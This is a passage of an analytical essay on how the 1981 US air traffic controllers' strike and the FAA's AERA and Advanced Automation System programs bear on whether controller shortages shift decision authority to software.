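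## What followed earlier crises

SMART has been in use for only a few months, too short a time to show whether people gradually stop making the decisions. The controllers' strike of 1981 offers a longer record and a more severe shortage. It removed most of the workforce within days, when the FAA was already designing software to keep aircraft apart. If a shortage of controllers pushes authority toward machines, the effect should have appeared then.

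### Two thirds of the workforce gone in three days

On 3 August 1981 the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization went on strike. About 11,400 of the 17,272 people in the controller workforce walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. President Reagan gave the strikers until 5 August to return, then fired the 11,345 who stayed out. In October the union lost its right to represent controllers, according to the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*.

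The number of fully qualified FAA controllers fell even more sharply than overall staffing, from 13,200 before the strike to about 3,400 after it, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986).

According to h2g2's *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, a user-written history, about 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers filled some of the gap left by the strike, working alongside the controllers who had stayed. About half of scheduled flights flew at first. Within two months the system could handle between 75% and 83% of the airlines' earlier schedule.

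The FAA made up the rest by limiting traffic, and private and corporate aircraft bore most of the cuts. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* reported that these aircraft normally accounted for about 44% of controllers' workload, and that the FAA let its centers accept only about 35% as many of them as before. On those figures, this measure alone removed more than a quarter of the work. The agency also seems to have spaced flights further apart, since GAO's *National Airspace System Plan Delays* later mentions a plan to restore the minimum separation used before the strike.

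The NTSB interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors in August and September 1981 and concluded that the FAA had kept the system running without compromising any basic procedure. But the investigation covered only the first two months after the controllers' strike, and rebuilding the workforce took years.

The FAA lifted the last of its special limits in December 1983, 28 months after the strike. By September 1985 it had only 8,300 fully qualified controllers, 63% of the pre-strike number, according to *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986). The government had waived a promotion rule so that trainees could qualify in about half the usual four to five years. About half of the recruits failed or withdrew, compared with the 35% the FAA had planned for.

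McLure's testimony for GAO concerned six towers and radar rooms around Newark and New York. Between 1981 and 1985, traffic there grew by 18% while the number of fully qualified controllers fell by 44%, so each of these controllers was handling roughly twice as much traffic. Counting trainees barely changes the result. Of the radar controllers surveyed there, 77% said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times, while their facility managers thought this was true of 1%.

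Most controllers in GAO's national survey still rated the system's safety as adequate or better, but the Flight Safety Foundation, which reviewed the findings at GAO's request, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. GAO recommended that the FAA limit traffic again until it met its goals for qualified staff and overtime.

Rehiring the fired controllers would have been the quickest remedy, because they already knew the work. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) found that 94% of them were interested in returning, and in 1986 some members of Congress were still trying to bring back 500 a year. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) reported that ten years after the strike the FAA was still about 700 controllers short of a goal of 18,300, and that some of the busiest facilities were well below their share.

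So people kept the system running during the emergency by working harder and handling fewer flights. This fits the reliance view, although it meant years of heavy workloads and overtime for controllers.

### A plan for software that issues instructions

*Back To The Future*, a paper by the controllers' federation IFATCA, links the strike to a project launched after the dismissals that would "simply replace those pesky and disruptive controllers with automation". The project, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), was software that would plan aircraft paths and issue clearances.

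However, the FAA's interest in this kind of automation predates the strike. *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) set out the whole idea for the agency on 24 March 1981, more than four months before the strike, and *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control* dates the agency's interest to the mid-1970s.

The original case for AERA relied heavily on saving fuel. Until shortly before the 1981 report, flights from New York to Washington had to stay at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, below the 24,000 to 26,000 feet that airlines wanted, which made them burn 7% to 8% more fuel. The rule kept them clear of higher traffic, but on one restricted route in the Northeast the two streams would have conflicted only 1% of the time. Software that could find those conflicts would let the other 99% of flights climb. Even before the strike, the FAA also wanted to handle more traffic without hiring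 more controllers.

The strike may still have helped politically. In January 1982 the FAA released its National Airspace System Plan, a program to replace the country's air traffic control equipment over about 20 years. Its aims included merging facilities, standardizing computers and relying more on automation, according to GAO (1982).

The FAA planned to introduce AERA in stages. Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, explain what the software and the controller would do at each one:

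| Stage | Software | Controller | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERA 1 | Predicts paths, flags conflicts and gives reminders | Decides on every instruction | Informs |
| AERA 2.01 | Suggests a general maneuver | Fills in the details | Recommends |
| AERA 2.02 | Offers several complete solutions and sends the approved one to the cockpit | Chooses one or works out another | Recommends |
| AERA 2.03 | Offers one solution and sends the instruction after a set delay | Approves the solution and can still hold or cancel the instruction | Between recommending and acting |
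| AERA 3 | Solves many routine conflicts and sends the instructions | Handles unusual cases and may step in | Acts unless stopped |

Moving from stage 2.02 to 2.03 would cut the solutions the software suggests from several to one. Suppose two aircraft are due to conflict in ten minutes. At 2.02, the controller might see three solutions, such as a climb, a turn and a change of speed, and would have to compare them. At 2.03, the software would show only the climb. The controller could reject it, but would have to think of an alternative alone, which takes more time than picking one from a list.

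AERA 3 would have met the strict test for a shift of authority, because routine decisions that controllers once made would have taken effect without their approval. The FAA expected to notify controllers in advance "as feasible" and to let them cancel the software's plans. Controllers would have kept ultimate responsibility, even though the software's solutions would have gone ahead in most cases. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis called the controller "the manager of AERA".

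The designers wanted traffic to thin out automatically if a center failed, until the remaining controllers could separate it with whatever equipment still worked. The software would continuously prepare backup clearances and store them at neighboring facilities, so that somebody could send them to pilots. This plan handled the problem of taking over by hand better than much of what came later, but nobody got to test it in service.

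Lipps and Swedish described the last stage, full automation, as a goal that the FAA might never completely achieve, and warned of problems with safety, training and acceptance by controllers if it automated too quickly. By 1985, however, the National Airspace System Plan scheduled AERA 1 for 1993 and the two later stages by 2000.

### Why AERA never took over

AERA needed much more powerful computers than the centers had. The FAA planned to supply them through the Advanced Automation System (AAS), which would replace the computers, software and workstations in towers, approach control and en route centers. It chose IBM to build the system in July 1988, at an estimated cost of $4.3 billion, and expected to finish in 1998.

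By late 1993, the estimated cost of the FAA's Advanced Automation System was $5.9 billion. An FAA task force then put the most likely cost at $6.9 billion and expected the new en route workstations to arrive more than four years late. In *Advanced Automation System*, GAO's April testimony to Congress, Li (1994) blamed the overruns and delays on an overambitious plan, weak oversight of IBM and the FAA's inability to settle its requirements.

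The third problem, which affected the whole program, was that the FAA had not settled its requirements. It had asked for a system that could merge more than 230 control facilities into 23, but in 1993 it decided to merge only a few. Redesigning one component to fit that decision added about $100 million to the cost, and other changes to the workstation software added another $100 million. FAA officials were also slow to agree on the format of electronic flight strips, and programmers cannot finish a screen until its contents are decided. In March 1994 IBM had almost 2,100 open reports of software problems.

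The reliability requirements made this work harder. The software had to process radar and flight data within seconds and recover from failures without losing data. In one demonstration, IBM ran it on 62 consoles for 49 hours, almost twice as long as the test required, but the contract called for 210 consoles running continuously. The FAA also had not decided how to keep the system available during software updates, and the proposed solutions would cost about $350 million.

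The FAA restructured the program later in 1994 because of severe cost, schedule and technical problems, according to GAO (1998). In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, Gary Nelson (2024) says that Congress canceled it. Nelson worked on AERA at MITRE, the research organization that developed it for the FAA, and still regrets the decision.

Nelson blames management and tight federal budgets, and rejects the common criticism that the plan tried to do too much at once. He recalls that his team's 1987 risk analysis predicted costs close to those that alarmed Congress seven years later, though he no longer has the exact figures. If he is right, the FAA signed a contract based on estimates that its own advisers already thought too low, which supports Li's account.

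By his account, the MITRE team expected airlines to gain more from AERA than the whole program cost. But it found that savings on staff and maintenance would be "at best neutral" for the FAA's own budget. The new workstations had more parts to maintain, and controllers' pay depended on how busy their facility was, so merging facilities would raise salaries even if it reduced staff numbers. The FAA would have paid for the software while the airlines saved fuel, which doesn't fit the drift view's assumption that software becomes attractive because it is cheaper than staff.

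The FAA put the cost of AERA at about $240 million, or 4% of the $5.9 billion total. The AAS ran into trouble mainly over workstations and their software, long before controllers had to decide whether to trust a machine to separate aircraft. Its problems are therefore weak evidence of whether AERA 3 would have worked.

Nelson knew of only one piece of AERA that the FAA had put into use by 2011, a version of the flight plan conflict probe. The conflict probe in today's ERAM does the same kind of job. It gives en route controllers information, whereas the 13 years of work on AERA had aimed at software that would act on its own.

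The strike had a more lasting effect on planning. Nelson says that traffic flow management became a distinct function after 1981 because, with so few controllers left, someone had to supervise the flow across many sectors. The FAA had used central flow control since 1970, so the strike expanded an existing practice. Some authority moved from controllers to other people, the traffic managers, who now receive advice from SMART.

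### NextGen's promises and results

The next large program, NextGen, raised similar hopes. Get the Flick (2010), a controller's blog, compared press coverage of satellite-based ADS-B with the old publicity for AERA. According to one article, pilots would be able to keep a safe distance from each other "with less assistance from air controllers".

Controllers now have ADS-B, but they use it mostly as another source of aircraft positions. When Nelson worked on it at the FAA around 2010, his task was to feed its reports into the radar picture that approach controllers already used. The inspector general found that NextGen had delivered only 16% of its expected benefits after $36 billion in spending, which suggests that much of the rest of the program failed, as AERA had. Nelson thinks NextGen's managers spent too much effort describing the whole system and too little coordinating the projects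 that would build it.

In two successive programs, the FAA promised software that would reduce the need for controllers but delivered software that gave them better information. The tools view predicts this result, but the plans for AERA 3 show that officials had intended to shift authority from controllers to software.

### Resistance, technology or hiring?

Resistance by controllers is the weakest explanation. The government had just destroyed their union, so they had little power to block anything. The FAA consulted teams of controllers about AERA, and Nelson believes that he and his colleagues had some success persuading them that supervising the software would be better than separating aircraft by hand. He had an interest in believing this, but Li does not name controller opposition as a cause of the delays either.

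Traffic recovered because the FAA hired more controllers. It lifted its traffic limits in 1983, and the first labor-saving software was not due until at least the early 1990s. Airlines would not wait a decade for AERA, so the agency had to train people regardless of its views on automation. Yet hiring did not end the shortage, which still concerned GAO in 1991, and the FAA kept working on AERA throughout. If the software had been ready in 1988, the agency would have had good reason to use it.

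The best explanation for why controllers kept their authority after the emergency is therefore that the system was never built. The strike shows that a safety-critical system can take so long to build that a crisis is over, or has become normal, before the system is ready. It doesn't show that people are irreplaceable, or that the FAA would have refused to replace them.

The FAA also took a risk by setting out to rebuild its workforce with several thousand fewer controllers than before the strike. Its stated reason was that it had been overstaffed, and there is no good evidence that it lowered the number because it was counting on AERA. Even so, controllers in the late 1980s had heavy workloads, and the promised software was still years away.

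One later accident was followed by a greater role for automation. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. Nelson says the apparent cause was a controller's instruction that overrode a warning from a cockpit collision avoidance system. Pilots must now follow the system when the two conflict. Giving it priority was fairly easy because the equipment was already on board, whereas AERA would have needed new computers in every en route center.

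### What has changed since 1981

Machine learning, the most obvious difference from earlier attempts, may matter less than it seems. In 1981 the AERA team concluded that existing equipment could handle the automation it wanted. Better predictions would help with storms and crowded airspace, where the team expected its own methods to struggle, but they would not have settled the format of a flight strip or kept 210 consoles running. Bedford is therefore only partly right that earlier attempts failed because the technology was inadequate.

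A bigger weakness in the comparison with AERA is that data links have improved. AERA's later stages depended on sending written clearances to aircraft, and few aircraft could receive them in the 1980s. ERAM now supports Data Communications, the program for exchanging such messages, according to FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, so this obstacle to software that issues clearances itself is much smaller.

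The most important difference is that a planning tool no longer has to wait for a new control system. SMART runs alongside the existing equipment and went from contract to nationwide use in less than five months. In 1994 the FAA similarly planned to give traffic managers an early version of AERA before controllers got it, but even that was more than a year away. The strike is poor evidence that planning decisions will stay with people, because software can now reach the planners while the shortage is still going on.

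Today's shortage is also slower, which leaves more time to develop software. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because the 1981 shortage began suddenly but lasted at least ten years, long enough for a working AERA to have helped. Still, a gradual shortage removes the pressure to act at once. The FAA can leave a position empty for years while it looks for a tool to ease the work, whereas in August 1981 it needed thousands of people within days.

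Software that separates aircraft still faces the old obstacles. It must run without interruption, controllers must be able to take over when it fails, and the FAA must settle its requirements before contractors build to them. In December 2025 the agency was still asking companies for ideas for the common automation platform, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry input on common automation platform* (2025). Like the AAS, the platform is meant to put en route and approach control on one system. Controllers also have a union again, so they are better placed to object than they were in the 1980s.
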